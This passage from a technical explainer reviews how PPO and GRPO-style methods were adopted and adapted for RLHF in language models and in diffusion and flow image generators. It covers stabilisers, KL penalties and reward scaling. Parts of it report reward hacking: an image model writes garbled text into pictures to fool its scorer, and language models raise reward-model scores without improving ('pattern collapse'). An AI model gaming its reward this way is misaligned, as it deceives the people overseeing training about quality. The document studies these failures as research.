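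Meta's developers came somewhat closer to testing alternatives with Llama 2 (2023), which has up to 70 billion parameters. They described PPO simply as the standard method in the field. They trained early versions of the chat model by supervised fine-tuning on the best of several sampled responses, and later added PPO on top. Because they applied the two methods in sequence, it is hard to say what either would have achieved alone.

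### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

Ouyang and colleagues made one notable addition to the method. After PPO, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. They called this loss an alignment tax, and tried to reduce it by adding ordinary next-token prediction to the objective:

objective = E [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + c · E_pretrain [ log π(z) ]

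The first average, taken over prompts and the policy's own responses, contains the reward and a penalty for drifting from π_SFT, the model after supervised fine-tuning. The second covers passages z from the pretraining data, and the constant c sets its weight. Each update therefore combines a PPO gradient with one that makes ordinary text more likely. The researchers called this version PPO-ptx and usually meant it when they wrote "InstructGPT".

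The mix reduced the drops in performance on every benchmark, and the model outscored GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. It still scored below GPT-3 on translation and on two reading-comprehension tests. The mix hardly changed labellers' preferences.

Raising the KL penalty instead worked less well, because it greatly reduced the reward and the scores on the two reading tests never fully recovered. This is probably because the penalty compares the models only on responses to the training prompts, so an ability that those responses don't require can fade without increasing the penalty. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material, but it also includes a lot of content that developers don't want, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that mixing it in could make some undesirable behaviour more likely.

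### From robots to text

By this time PPO was working under conditions very different from those of 2017.

| | Simulated robots | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random weights | A pretrained model |
| Possible actions | Forces on a few joints | 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 |
| When the main reward arrives | At nearly every step | At the end of the response |
| Where the reward comes from | A formula in the simulator | A model of human preferences |

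Limiting each update matters more when fine-tuning a pretrained language model than when training a robot from random weights, because a bad update can damage what the model learned in pretraining. GPT-3's pretraining took about 60 times as much computation as InstructGPT's PPO stage.

A policy that starts well also has less far to move. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. Their explanation was that a small change δ in the policy changes the reward in proportion to δ, while the KL divergence grows with δ². If that is right, most of the training takes place fairly close to the initial model. A limit on large moves might then do little in a typical run and matter mainly when something goes wrong.

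A large vocabulary suits policy gradient methods in general. A language model already gives a probability to every token, and PPO's critic adds only one number per position. Q-learning, an alternative, estimates a separate value for every possible action, which for a language model means tens of thousands of values at each step. This is feasible, and Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work that applied a form of Q-learning to dialogue, but it suits language models less naturally. A large vocabulary is less well suited to PPO's clipping rule, which considers one sampled token's probability at a time.

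Because the reward comes late, PPO relies more on the critic. Ouyang and colleagues described their setting as a bandit problem, with one response and one score per prompt, but PPO still has to divide the credit among the tokens. With λ at 0.95, the value from the robot experiments, the critic's last prediction error has a weight of 0.31 in the first token's advantage for a 24-token response, the length of Ziegler's style continuations. The weight falls to about 0.0015 for a 128-token response, the limit for most of Bai's experiments, and to practically zero for a 1,000-token response, the longest InstructGPT allowed.

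Finally, a stronger optimiser is not always better when the reward is learned. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to optimise the same reward model to increasing degrees. Labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, until higher scores went with worse summaries. Gaining the last few points is usually worthwhile in a game, but may be harmful with a learned reward. This gives developers less reason to look for the strongest optimiser and more reason to choose one they can control.

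Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradients because they wanted a method that could handle a changing reward, but this reason later no longer applied. Ziegler's team still retrained the reward model up to 19 times during a run, but a bug anywhere could break the whole process, and the team often found bad labels too late. Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting labels in large batches and kept the reward model fixed during each round of PPO. Bai's "online" training also kept the reward model fixed within each round, with a new policy and a new reward model roughly every week.

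### Which of PPO's advantages did language models use?

PPO's use of ordinary gradient steps mattered more as models grew, because TRPO needs curvature information, which takes a lot of computation for billions of weights. PPO also avoids TRPO's problems with dropout and shared networks, and OpenAI pointed out in 2017 that TRPO is hard to combine with extra terms in the training objective.

Developers of language models needed only some of this flexibility. Ziegler and colleagues turned dropout off when they trained the policy. They shared a network between policy and critic, but Stiennon and colleagues separated the two a year later. The freedom to add other losses proved more useful, since InstructGPT's training added a pretraining loss to the PPO objective.

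These reasons favour PPO over TRPO, but not over REINFORCE or A2C, which also take ordinary gradient steps and can just as easily include a pretraining loss. PPO's advantage over these simpler methods is a clipped objective that makes it safer to take several steps on the same data. This should be useful when generating text is slow, yet the teams reused their samples sparingly. Ziegler and colleagues took four gradient steps on each batch, compared with 320 in the smaller robot tasks. Bai and colleagues made between one and four passes over their samples, depending on the experiment.

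Reusing sampled outputs saves computing time but not much human effort, because a trained reward model can score any number of new outputs without another label. Ziegler's summarisers, for example, trained on two million samples with only 60,000 comparisons.

PPO's tolerance of imperfect settings seems to have partly carried over to language models. Ziegler and colleagues kept most of the library's default settings, and training worked. But their learning rates were roughly 20 to 40 times lower than the 0.0003 used for robots in 2017, and Bai and colleagues tried a variety of settings before choosing theirs.

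The remaining reason, and the only one anyone stated, is stability. It seems sensible because a bad update can do a lot of damage, but the evidence from Anthropic's own runs is mixed. Some runs became unstable despite PPO, and the researchers stopped them early. Smaller models were generally harder to stabilise, probably because the reward model had been trained on text from much larger models and theirs was different. More passes over each batch typically made training more stable, which is the opposite of what one would expect if repeated steps were the main danger. Without matching runs that left out the clipping, we can't tell how much PPO helped.

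### A house algorithm

The technical reasons make PPO a reasonable choice in 2019, but they don't fully explain why it was chosen over other algorithms. OpenAI's habits probably explain much of that preference. PPO had been the company's default reinforcement-learning algorithm for two years. Its Baselines library also offered TRPO and ACER, but Ziegler and colleagues used the library's PPO2, a version of PPO for graphics processors that ran about three times faster on Atari than the earlier one.

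Many of the same people worked on these projects. Alec Radford, one of PPO's five inventors, worked on both the Ziegler and the Stiennon papers, and John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, worked on InstructGPT. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown contributed to the 2017 work on human preferences and to Ziegler's language models. Both later moved to Anthropic, where Amodei led the effort to build and test the reinforcement-learning infrastructure behind Bai's assistants.

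OpenAI's game-playing systems may have added to its language researchers' confidence in PPO. Lambert counts OpenAI Five, which mastered the video game Dota 2, among the algorithm's successes, and it showed that PPO could work at a very large scale. But neither Ziegler and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues cited the Dota project, so its influence is a guess.

Choices at other laboratories fit the institutional explanation quite well. DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow (2022) learned from human preferences much as InstructGPT did, but its developers used A2C, which grew out of DeepMind's own research. Google's LaMDA, another 2022 dialogue system, used human ratings and supervised learning but no reinforcement learning, as Bai and colleagues noted. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, used PPO. Three or four laboratories are a small sample, but these systems all held conversations or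 followed instructions, and the researchers' backgrounds predict their algorithms better than the tasks do.

Other policy gradient methods had also been used to train text models. In the 2015 work on exposure bias discussed earlier, Ranzato and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models with REINFORCE after initial supervised training. Bahdanau and others published an actor-critic method for generating sequences in 2016. OpenAI's team therefore had at least two simpler or older alternatives when it chose a method for GPT-2, and it adopted PPO, which the company already used.

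### ChatGPT and the open-source libraries

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its preference for PPO spread to other developers. Lambert recalls that people widely knew ChatGPT used a variant of PPO, and that many early efforts elsewhere built on this. Copying the known method was the obvious first step for a team trying to reproduce ChatGPT's behaviour, because an unfamiliar algorithm would have added another possible cause of any disappointing result.

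Public code made it easier for developers to copy earlier work that used PPO. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues released training code limited to a model with 124 million parameters. The PPO trainer in TRL, an open-source library started in 2020, was based on their method. In 2022, the research group CarperAI released trlX, which offered PPO for larger models. In 2023, Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat, a package that covered the stages of InstructGPT's training, ending with PPO.

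These libraries and ChatGPT's success help explain why PPO spread so widely on so little comparative evidence, although they came too late to explain OpenAI's original decision. A developer in 2023 could download a working PPO trainer and cite ChatGPT as proof that the method worked. Testing REINFORCE properly meant writing and debugging more of the code oneself, and researchers took some time to make a serious case that this simpler method was good enough.

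## How was PPO adapted to image generators, and how does it fail there?

In May 2023, two teams independently published policy gradient methods for diffusion models, then the leading kind of image generator.

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. Pretraining mixes random noise into real images and teaches a network to undo a little of the damage. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up over a series of steps, often 50, with the prompt as a guide. At each step the network computes a mean for the next image, and the sampler adds a small amount of fresh noise:

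xₜ₋₁ = μ_θ(xₜ, t, c) + σₜ ε

Here xₜ is the noisy image with t steps left, c is the prompt, μ_θ is the mean, σₜ is the fixed size of the noise at that step, and ε is a set of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

### Denoising as a decision process

PPO requires the probability of each action under the old and new policies. Nobody can compute the probability of a finished image, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of the countless sequences of noisy images that could have led to it. But a single denoising step is a draw from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so a short formula gives its probability density.

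*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treated each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, which becomes part of the next state. The reward is zero until the last step, when a scorer rates the finished image.

In an image generator, an action consists of thousands of continuous numbers instead of one token. The probability ratio depends on the distance between the network's mean and the image that the old policy sampled. It rises above 1 if an update moves the mean closer to that image and falls if the mean moves away.

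### DDPO

The algorithm of Black and colleagues, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), comes in a plain REINFORCE version and a version with PPO's clipped objective. One round of the clipped version goes as follows:

1. Generate 256 images, keeping the noisy image from every step.
2. Score the finished images.
3. From each score, subtract the running average for the same prompt, and divide by the running standard deviation. The result is the advantage of all 50 steps.
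4. Split the images into four minibatches and take one clipped gradient step on each.

DDPO replaces the critic with a running average of the scores for each prompt. This makes it very similar to GRPO, which was published the following year. The main difference is that GRPO averages the scores of a fresh group of outputs, while DDPO's average also includes scores for outputs from older versions of the policy.

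Black and colleagues used a clipping range of 0.0001, which is 2,000 times narrower than the usual 0.2, and wrote only that they had found such a small range necessary. Measurements on later image models in *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) suggest why. The probability ratios in those models typically stayed between 0.999 and 1.001, so a range of 0.2 would have clipped almost nothing.

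The team trained Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, on four rewards. The first favoured images with small file sizes after JPEG compression, and the second favoured large ones. The third was an aesthetic score, predicted by a model trained on 176,000 human ratings. For the fourth, a vision-language model described the image, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt.

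On the first three rewards, DDPO beat reward-weighted regression, which trains a model to imitate its own outputs in proportion to their scores. After 20,000 scored images, the average aesthetic score for the prompt "wolf" rose from 5.95 to 6.63. Steering the original model with the predictor's gradients during sampling reached 6.14 and took almost two minutes per image.

With the fourth reward, the model learned to draw a dolphin riding a bike, which the original model had never managed. If a model always fails on a prompt, training on that prompt gives no useful signal, so it must have learned this from other prompts. Nearly all the images also turned into cartoons, although nobody had asked for that style.

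### Does the clipped objective help?

Black and colleagues found that the clipped version did slightly better than plain REINFORCE, probably, they thought, because it took four gradient steps per round instead of one. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) compared the methods more carefully in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*. They trained a later version of Stable Diffusion to give objects the colours, shapes and textures named in the prompt, then tested it on new prompts. In this table, PPO means DDPO's clipped version, and each score is the average of three runs.

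| Method | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.644 | 0.533 | 0.636 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.666 |
| PPO | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 |
| LOOP, two images per prompt | 0.679 | 0.575 | 0.694 |
| LOOP, four images per prompt | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.752 |

PPO beat both forms of REINFORCE on all three tasks. In a separate test, removing the clipping made training less stable and lowered the final reward. These results favour the clipped objective, and they come from the kind of matched comparison that the early work on language models lacked. They do not show whether a critic helps, because none of these methods has one.

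Gupta and colleagues proposed LOOP, which keeps the clipping but samples several images for each prompt and uses the average score of the others as each image's baseline. With four images per prompt, it improved on PPO by 9 to 18%. Both methods used the same number of prompts, though, so LOOP generated and scored four times as many images. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method does better for the same amount of computing, which matters more when prompts are easy to get, as they usually are. With two images per prompt, LOOP did about as well as PPO, despite generating twice as many images.

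### DPOK and direct back-propagation

The other method from May 2023, *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), used a plain policy gradient, with clipping as an option. Its main addition was a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. Ideally the penalty would measure the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images, but that can't be computed either. Fan and colleagues proved that this divergence is at most the sum of the divergences at the individual steps. At each step, both models' distributions are Gaussians with the same variance, so the divergence is easy to compute as the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance.

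Black and colleagues compared DDPO with the published DPOK results on four prompts. DDPO scored higher on all four, although it used no penalty and trained one model for all the prompts, whereas DPOK trained a separate model for each. The two teams used different settings, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

Images also allow a more direct approach. As long as the random noise stays the same, the next image in a diffusion model changes smoothly with the weights, unlike a choice of token. If the scorer is a neural network, one can therefore differentiate its score through all the denoising steps. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced this method as DRaFT, along with more efficient variants that differentiate through only some of the steps. According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement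 Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), DRaFT reached higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning did.

Fan and colleagues had considered this approach and rejected it because differentiating through many steps takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable. The approach also can't use scorers that have no derivative, such as the size of a JPEG file or a program that counts objects. Policy gradients can use any scorer, which is probably the best reason to accept their noisier updates.

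### Adding noise to flow models

By 2025, many leading image generators used flow matching. A flow model learns from straight-line blends xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ of an image x₀ and pure noise x₁. The network predicts the velocity v = x₁ − x₀. The sampler starts from random noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards to an image, with no further randomness.

Reinforcement learning can't work well like this. The policy has no way to try out different steps, and the probability that PPO's ratio requires becomes expensive to compute. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both problems by adding noise at each step and compensating for it:

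xₜ₊Δₜ = xₜ + [ v + (σₜ² / 2t)(xₜ + (1 − t)v) ] Δt + σₜ √|Δt| ε

Time runs from 1 to 0, so Δt is negative. The first term in the square brackets is the ordinary step, and the last term of the equation is the fresh noise. xₜ + (1 − t)v is the model's current estimate of x₁, the pure noise in the blend, so the middle term removes a little extra noise to offset what the sampler adds. If the steps are small enough, the images at every noise level have the same distribution as before. But each step is now a Gaussian draw, so GRPO can be applied in the same way as it is to text.

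Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 24 images per prompt. Its accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear in the right numbers, colours and positions, rose from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its accuracy in rendering text rose from 59% to 92%. Some of the skill carried over to new cases, as after training on prompts that asked for two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

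Adding too little noise slowed learning, while adding too much ruined the images and left every reward at zero. Training used 10 denoising steps instead of the 40 used afterwards, which made it more than four times faster. The 10-step images had visible flaws, but GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better than the others.

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, added noise in much the same way and applied GRPO to both diffusion and flow models. On an early Stable Diffusion model, it raised a human-preference score from 0.239 to 0.365. DDPO reached 0.297, while ReFL, which works only when the scorer can be differentiated, came close at 0.357.

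Xue and colleagues also trained HunyuanVideo, a video generator. Its score for visual quality rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and its score for motion from 1.37 to 3.85. The same scorer supplied the reward, so these gains show that the optimisation worked but are weaker evidence that the videos improved. By March 2026, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) listed methods derived from Flow-GRPO for video, speech and 3D generation.

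### Over-optimised scorers and lost diversity

A policy can raise its score without improving its images. When Black and colleagues rewarded a model long enough for producing images with large file sizes, it produced pure noise. When they rewarded it for drawing the right number of animals, it learned to write the number into the picture. One image of eight turtles included the text "sixx ttutttas", which was enough to fool the vision-language model that scored it. They had no general remedy and picked the last version of each model before it deteriorated.

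The usual remedy is a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues trained with and without one and measured image quality with a separate scorer. The original model scored 4.07.

| Training reward | Reward score with penalty | Reward score without | Quality with penalty | Quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object placement | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Written text | 0.92 | 0.93 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| Human preference | 23.31 | 23.41 | 4.22 | 4.16 |

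The KL penalty prevented most of the damage to image quality. Training took longer, but the run with the penalty reached almost the same final reward as the run without it. This doesn't fit the suggestion, from earlier work that Black and colleagues had cited, that a KL penalty might be no better than stopping early.

Quality barely changed in the human-preference runs, but without the penalty the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The penalty also prevented this loss of diversity.

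Xue and colleagues, however, saw little difference when they left the penalty out, so they dropped it. The two findings may be compatible. Xue's team mainly rewarded aesthetics and how well an image matched its prompt, and Liu's team also found no loss of quality when they used a preference reward. None of the main image scores that Xue's team reported measures diversity, so they could easily have missed a loss of it.

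Their own remedy was to use more than one scorer. When they trained the flow model FLUX on the human-preference score alone, that score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but accuracy on GenEval fell from 66% to 56%. They also noted that such training tends to give images an unnatural, "oily" look. Adding a second scorer, which checks whether the image matches the prompt, raised GenEval accuracy to 69%. The preference score then reached only 0.343, which is consistent with part of the earlier gain having been spurious.

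Sampling more images per prompt may also preserve diversity. Gupta and colleagues tested this on four animal prompts, too few to settle the matter, by measuring how much the images for each prompt differed from one another. PPO's images differed least for every prompt, while LOOP with four images per prompt combined the highest rewards with high diversity. The researchers suggest that comparing several images reinforces all those that score above average, rather than just one successful kind.

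### Equal credit for every step

*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that these methods, like GRPO for text, give every step of a rollout the same advantage. But early, noisy steps settle the layout of an image, while late steps fill in the detail. If an image has a good layout but smudged lettering, these methods reward or penalise the steps behind both equally.

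*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) proposes estimating the reward at intermediate steps and crediting each step with the change it produces. If the estimate goes from 0.3 to 0.7 and then to 0.6, the first step earns +0.4 and the second −0.1, whereas equal credit would treat them alike. This does part of a critic's job without training one, but it depends on the scorer producing reliable scores for unfinished images.

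The starting noise also affects the final image, but the policy doesn't choose it, so a lucky start can make ordinary steps look good. Xue and colleagues found that giving each video in a group different starting noise led to unstable training and inflated rewards, and they solved this by using the same noise for the whole group. Lucky starts could plausibly explain these results, though they did not test this.

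Wang and colleagues also tested the weighting from another variant, TempFlow-GRPO, which adjusts each step's influence according to its noise level. The reward rose much faster, but image quality started to fall much earlier.

### Ratios that shift with the noise level

The failure most specific to PPO is in its clipping. Wang and colleagues found that the probability ratios in Flow-GRPO training averaged below 1 and that their spread varied greatly between steps. No ratio exceeded the upper clipping limit. Many fell below the lower limit, but only at the final step.

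Only the upper limit applies to images with a positive advantage, so nothing restrained the push towards whatever the scorer liked.

Wang's team traced the shift to the Gaussian formula. Let d be the distance an update has moved the mean, measured in units of the noise added at that step, and let z be a random number from a standard bell curve. Then:

log ρ = −d²/2 − d·z

The first term is always negative, and it becomes more negative as the noise shrinks, because the same movement is then larger relative to the noise.

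That can't be the whole explanation. A true probability ratio averages exactly 1 over samples from the old policy, because a few large values offset the many small ones. And if the ratios stay within about 0.001 of 1, d must also be about 0.001, which makes the shift less than a millionth. The rest of the explanation is probably that the training code averages the log-probabilities of all the numbers in an image instead of adding them up.

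Suppose an image has 65,536 numbers and d is 4. The summed log ratio has a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 4. Dividing by 65,536 reduces these to −0.00012 and 0.00006. With a clipping range of 0.0001, about 64% of the ratios fall below the lower limit and about one in 7,000 exceeds the upper one. This is close to the pattern Wang's team saw at the final step.

Their method, GRPO-Guard, adds d²/2 back to the log ratio and rescales the result so that the spread no longer depends on the noise schedule. It also reweights the steps, because the gradients at low noise were about 20 times as large as those at high noise. After reweighting, they were about 2.5 times as large. The next table compares GRPO-Guard with the standard methods, all without a KL penalty. Quality is an average of three other scorers, with the original model set to 1.

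| Model and reward | Reward score, standard | Reward score, GRPO-Guard | Quality, standard | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, objects | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, preference | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, objects | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

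Quality improved in every row at about the same reward. GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate, which may account for part of the gain. But in a separate test of the components, correcting the average ratio alone significantly slowed the loss of quality. The first row shows that a working clip is only a partial remedy, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't repair a flawed scorer.

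A KL penalty may protect image quality better than GRPO-Guard does. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 with GRPO-Guard, using object placement as the reward, lowered its ImageReward score from 1.06 to 0.87. In Liu's run with a KL penalty, the ImageReward score rose from 0.87 to 1.03. The two teams used different test prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Replacing or predicting the ratio

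Later work disagrees on whether to fix the ratio or replace it. *UniGRPO* (2026), which trains a model to reason in text before drawing, adopts GRPO-Guard's normalisation and keeps a KL penalty. *Stable-Layers* (2026), which works with a model that separates an image into layers, describes the two corrections as enough to make the penalty unnecessary.

*λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang, 2026) calculates in advance how the ratios will drift at each step, instead of estimating the drift from noisy measurements during training. It uses this prediction to calibrate the ratios and to set how much each step contributes to the update. It improved text accuracy and preference scores over the strongest existing stabiliser it was tested against.

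*Flow-DPPO* (2026) replaces ratio clipping with a limit on the divergence between the old and new policies, as Divergence PPO does for language models. In a Gaussian step, the divergence depends only on how far the mean has moved, but the ratio also depends on the noise the sampler drew, so the paper calls the ratio a noisy and biased stand-in for divergence. With the divergence limit, training stayed stable over several passes through the same images, while training with ratio clipping got worse. Reusing samples this way would be especially useful for long videos, which are slow to generate.

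Other researchers avoid the step probabilities. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) computes a substitute ratio from the squared error of the model's velocity predictions and clips that. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar substitute in a method called FPO. The original method is still in use. *CANDOR* (November 2026) builds on Flow-GRPO, including its clipped ratio and KL penalty. It notes that the Flow-GRPO code divides rewards by the standard deviation of the whole batch, while the published formula uses the standard deviation of each prompt's group.

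## How do the reward's scale and the drift penalty destabilise training?

PPO responds to the size of a reward as well as to which outputs score higher, so developers of language models often rescale rewards too. When a reward model supplies the scores, the usual training reward is:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π_ref is the reference model, and β multiplies the log-ratio to set the strength of the drift penalty. PPO usually applies to each token its own share of the penalty and adds the score at the last token.

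Multiplying every score by 10 is the same as dividing β by 10 and then multiplying the whole reward by 10. Suppose a response scores 2, its log-ratio is 5 and β is 0.1. Its training reward is 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. Multiplying the score by 10 raises the reward to 20 − 0.5 = 19.5. Keeping the score at 2 and lowering β to 0.01 gives a reward of 2 − 0.05 = 1.95, and multiplying that by 10 also gives 19.5.

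Dividing β by 10 changes the optimal policy, which weights each output by exp(r/β). A reward one point higher than another response's multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

Multiplying the whole reward by 10 mainly affects the critic. If its estimates also grow tenfold, an error of 0.5 becomes 5, and the squared error it minimises rises a hundredfold, from 0.25 to 25. The error is even larger if the critic still makes estimates on the old scale. The policy's gradient grows only tenfold, so if the policy and critic share a network, the critic's loss has more influence on the shared weights relative to the policy's. Adam, the optimiser most developers use, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of the effect of a constant factor but not of a sudden jump.

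### Scores with no fixed zero or scale

A reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for that prompt does not change the loss. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (Kutalev and Markoff, 2024) points out that a very good answer to one prompt may therefore score 1 while a mediocre answer to another scores 100.

The size of the difference between two responses' rewards isn't comparable between prompts either. In theory it should be, because the usual formula converts a one-point lead into the same probability of being preferred, whatever the prompt. But when one kind of response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the final gap depends on how long training lasted and what constrained the weights.

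A critic can learn to subtract a prompt's offset, but this takes time. If the typical score for a prompt is 100 and the critic's estimate is still 50, both good and bad responses get an advantage of about +50. GRPO avoids this problem because it compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt.

The distribution of scores also changes during training. The average rises as the policy learns, and the policy starts to generate text unlike the reward model's training data. Retraining the reward model during a run, as Ziegler's team did, can change the scale of the scores again.

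### Normalising and clipping the scores

Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the reward model's scores so that the original model's outputs had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation above the original model's average, and β keeps roughly the same meaning when the reward model changes. However, nothing limits the scores during training, so a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model might reach 10.

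Running normalisation keeps updating the mean and standard deviation from the scores seen in training. This keeps the rewards in a familiar range, but it also changes the strength of the drift penalty. Dividing scores by a standard deviation s has the same effect on the balance between score and penalty as multiplying β by s. If the spread of the scores falls from 2 to 0.5 because the policy now gives a narrower range of answers, the penalty becomes four times weaker even though β is unchanged. The moving mean also makes the critic's task harder, since a response of the same quality receives a lower reward later in the run. When Kutalev and Markoff tried this method, training often diverged suddenly.

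Clipping the reward sets any score beyond a limit to that limit, for example by counting anything above 5 as 5. This stops rare extreme scores from dominating an update, but it also removes the incentive to go beyond the limit, even through real improvement. A limit tied to the running mean protects less because it rises with the scores. If the limit is one standard deviation above the mean and the standard deviation stays at 1, a rise in the mean from 0 to 4 raises the limit from 1 to 5, so the policy can always gain by pushing the score higher.

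### Normalising the advantages

Many implementations instead rescale the advantages after estimating them, subtracting the batch mean from each and dividing the result by the batch's standard deviation. Lambert's sample PPO code in *Reinforcement Learning* includes this step and labels it optional but stable.

If all the rewards and the critic's estimates grow tenfold, the normalised advantages stay the same, so the overall scale doesn't affect the policy's update. But the critic still learns on the raw scale, and normalisation doesn't correct a β that is too small for the scores, because the penalty is already part of the reward.

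Kutalev and Markoff got much better results from this method than from running normalisation. It kept the size of the gradient roughly constant, which let them find settings that kept training stable for a long time. But a gradient of constant size becomes a problem once the policy has little left to learn.

Suppose that early in training the real differences between responses give advantages of +1 and −1, and that noise adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The batch's standard deviation is about 1, so dividing the advantages by it changes them little. Later, the real differences have shrunk to ±0.05, but the noise still has a standard deviation of 0.1.

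| | Real difference, raw | Noise, raw | Real difference, normalised | Noise, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Late updates would be small without normalisation, but with it they stay as large as before and consist mostly of noise. Kutalev and Markoff observed much the same thing when the average score stopped rising. The gradient kept its size but became chaotic, and the model gradually deteriorated. They had to stop early or lower the learning rate, and they tracked standard benchmarks to catch the decline.

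GRPO has the same weakness within each prompt, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Four responses that score 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 get the same advantages as four that score 0, 1, 2 and 3, although the differences between the first four are probably too small for a reward model to measure reliably. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 never produces such small differences.

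### Pattern collapse and PPO-max

Researchers at Fudan University and ByteDance made an early attempt to test these remedies side by side in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023). They ran most of their tests on a Chinese-language model with 7 billion parameters, using about 20,000 prompts that called for a helpful answer and 8,000 that tested harmlessness.

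With plain PPO, the reward rose and the losses converged smoothly, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the responses better. The policy had learned patterns that earned high scores from the reward model, which Zheng and colleagues called pattern collapse. The responses grew longer, the KL divergence from the original model rose, and the perplexity fell as the model became more certain of each next token. The distribution of scores kept its shape while training was stable, then developed a long tail.

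They then tried changes one at a time or in small combinations:

| Change to plain PPO | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | No real difference |
| Normalising rewards and clipping them tightly | Stable for a time, with signs that collapse would follow |
| Normalising advantages and clipping them tightly | Much like clipping the rewards |
| Changing the clipping range for the probability ratio | Little effect |
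| Adding an entropy bonus | Stable with the right limit on the bonus, but a 10% change in that limit made training fail |
| Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.05 | Stable for much longer |

Clipping the scores more loosely raised rewards late in training, but did not lead to responses that people preferred. Combining several kinds of clipping could also make training worse, because clipping the advantages interfered with clipping in the critic's loss.

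The KL penalty made the most difference. Bai and colleagues had found that it hardly mattered, but they used a coefficient of 0.001, 50 times smaller. We can't say how much weaker their penalty really was without knowing the scale of the two teams' scores.

Scale may also explain another of their findings. After 200 training steps, their reward model ranked responses about as accurately as it did after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step version. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap, so equally accurate reward models can give PPO very different rewards.

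The team combined the most useful changes into a recipe called PPO-max. It normalises and clips the scores using their running mean and variance, and adds the KL penalty at every token. The critic starts from the reward model's weights and trains for a while before the policy does. The recipe also limits gradient size, clips the critic's loss, keeps only a small buffer of old responses, and mixes in ordinary pretraining text, as InstructGPT did. Training with PPO-max remained stable for 10,000 steps.

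On English prompts that tested harmlessness, people preferred the PPO-max model's answer 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time, and the rest were ties. On prompts that tested helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. In harmlessness comparisons judged by GPT-4, the English model lost to ChatGPT 24% of the time, down from 45% before PPO.

These results show that the whole recipe worked. They are weaker evidence for its individual parts, because most of the separate tests compared training curves, which Zheng and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to quality. The team also acknowledged that they had tested the method at essentially one model size and had aimed for stability rather than the best final performance.

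### Instability and over-optimisation

Pattern collapse is a misleading name for a failure in which the training curves look fine. Lambert's *Regularization* uses the term over-optimisation for a model that learns too much from a particular reward and gets worse outside the training distribution. The policy earns higher scores, but the score no longer tracks quality. In an unstable run, by contrast, the optimisation itself fails. The reward swings wildly or falls, or the critic's loss jumps.

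Instability and over-optimisation need different remedies. A lower learning rate or a better critic may stabilise an unstable run, but an over-optimised policy would still exploit the reward model's flaws, only more steadily. The image model that learned to write the number of animals into its pictures was over-optimised.

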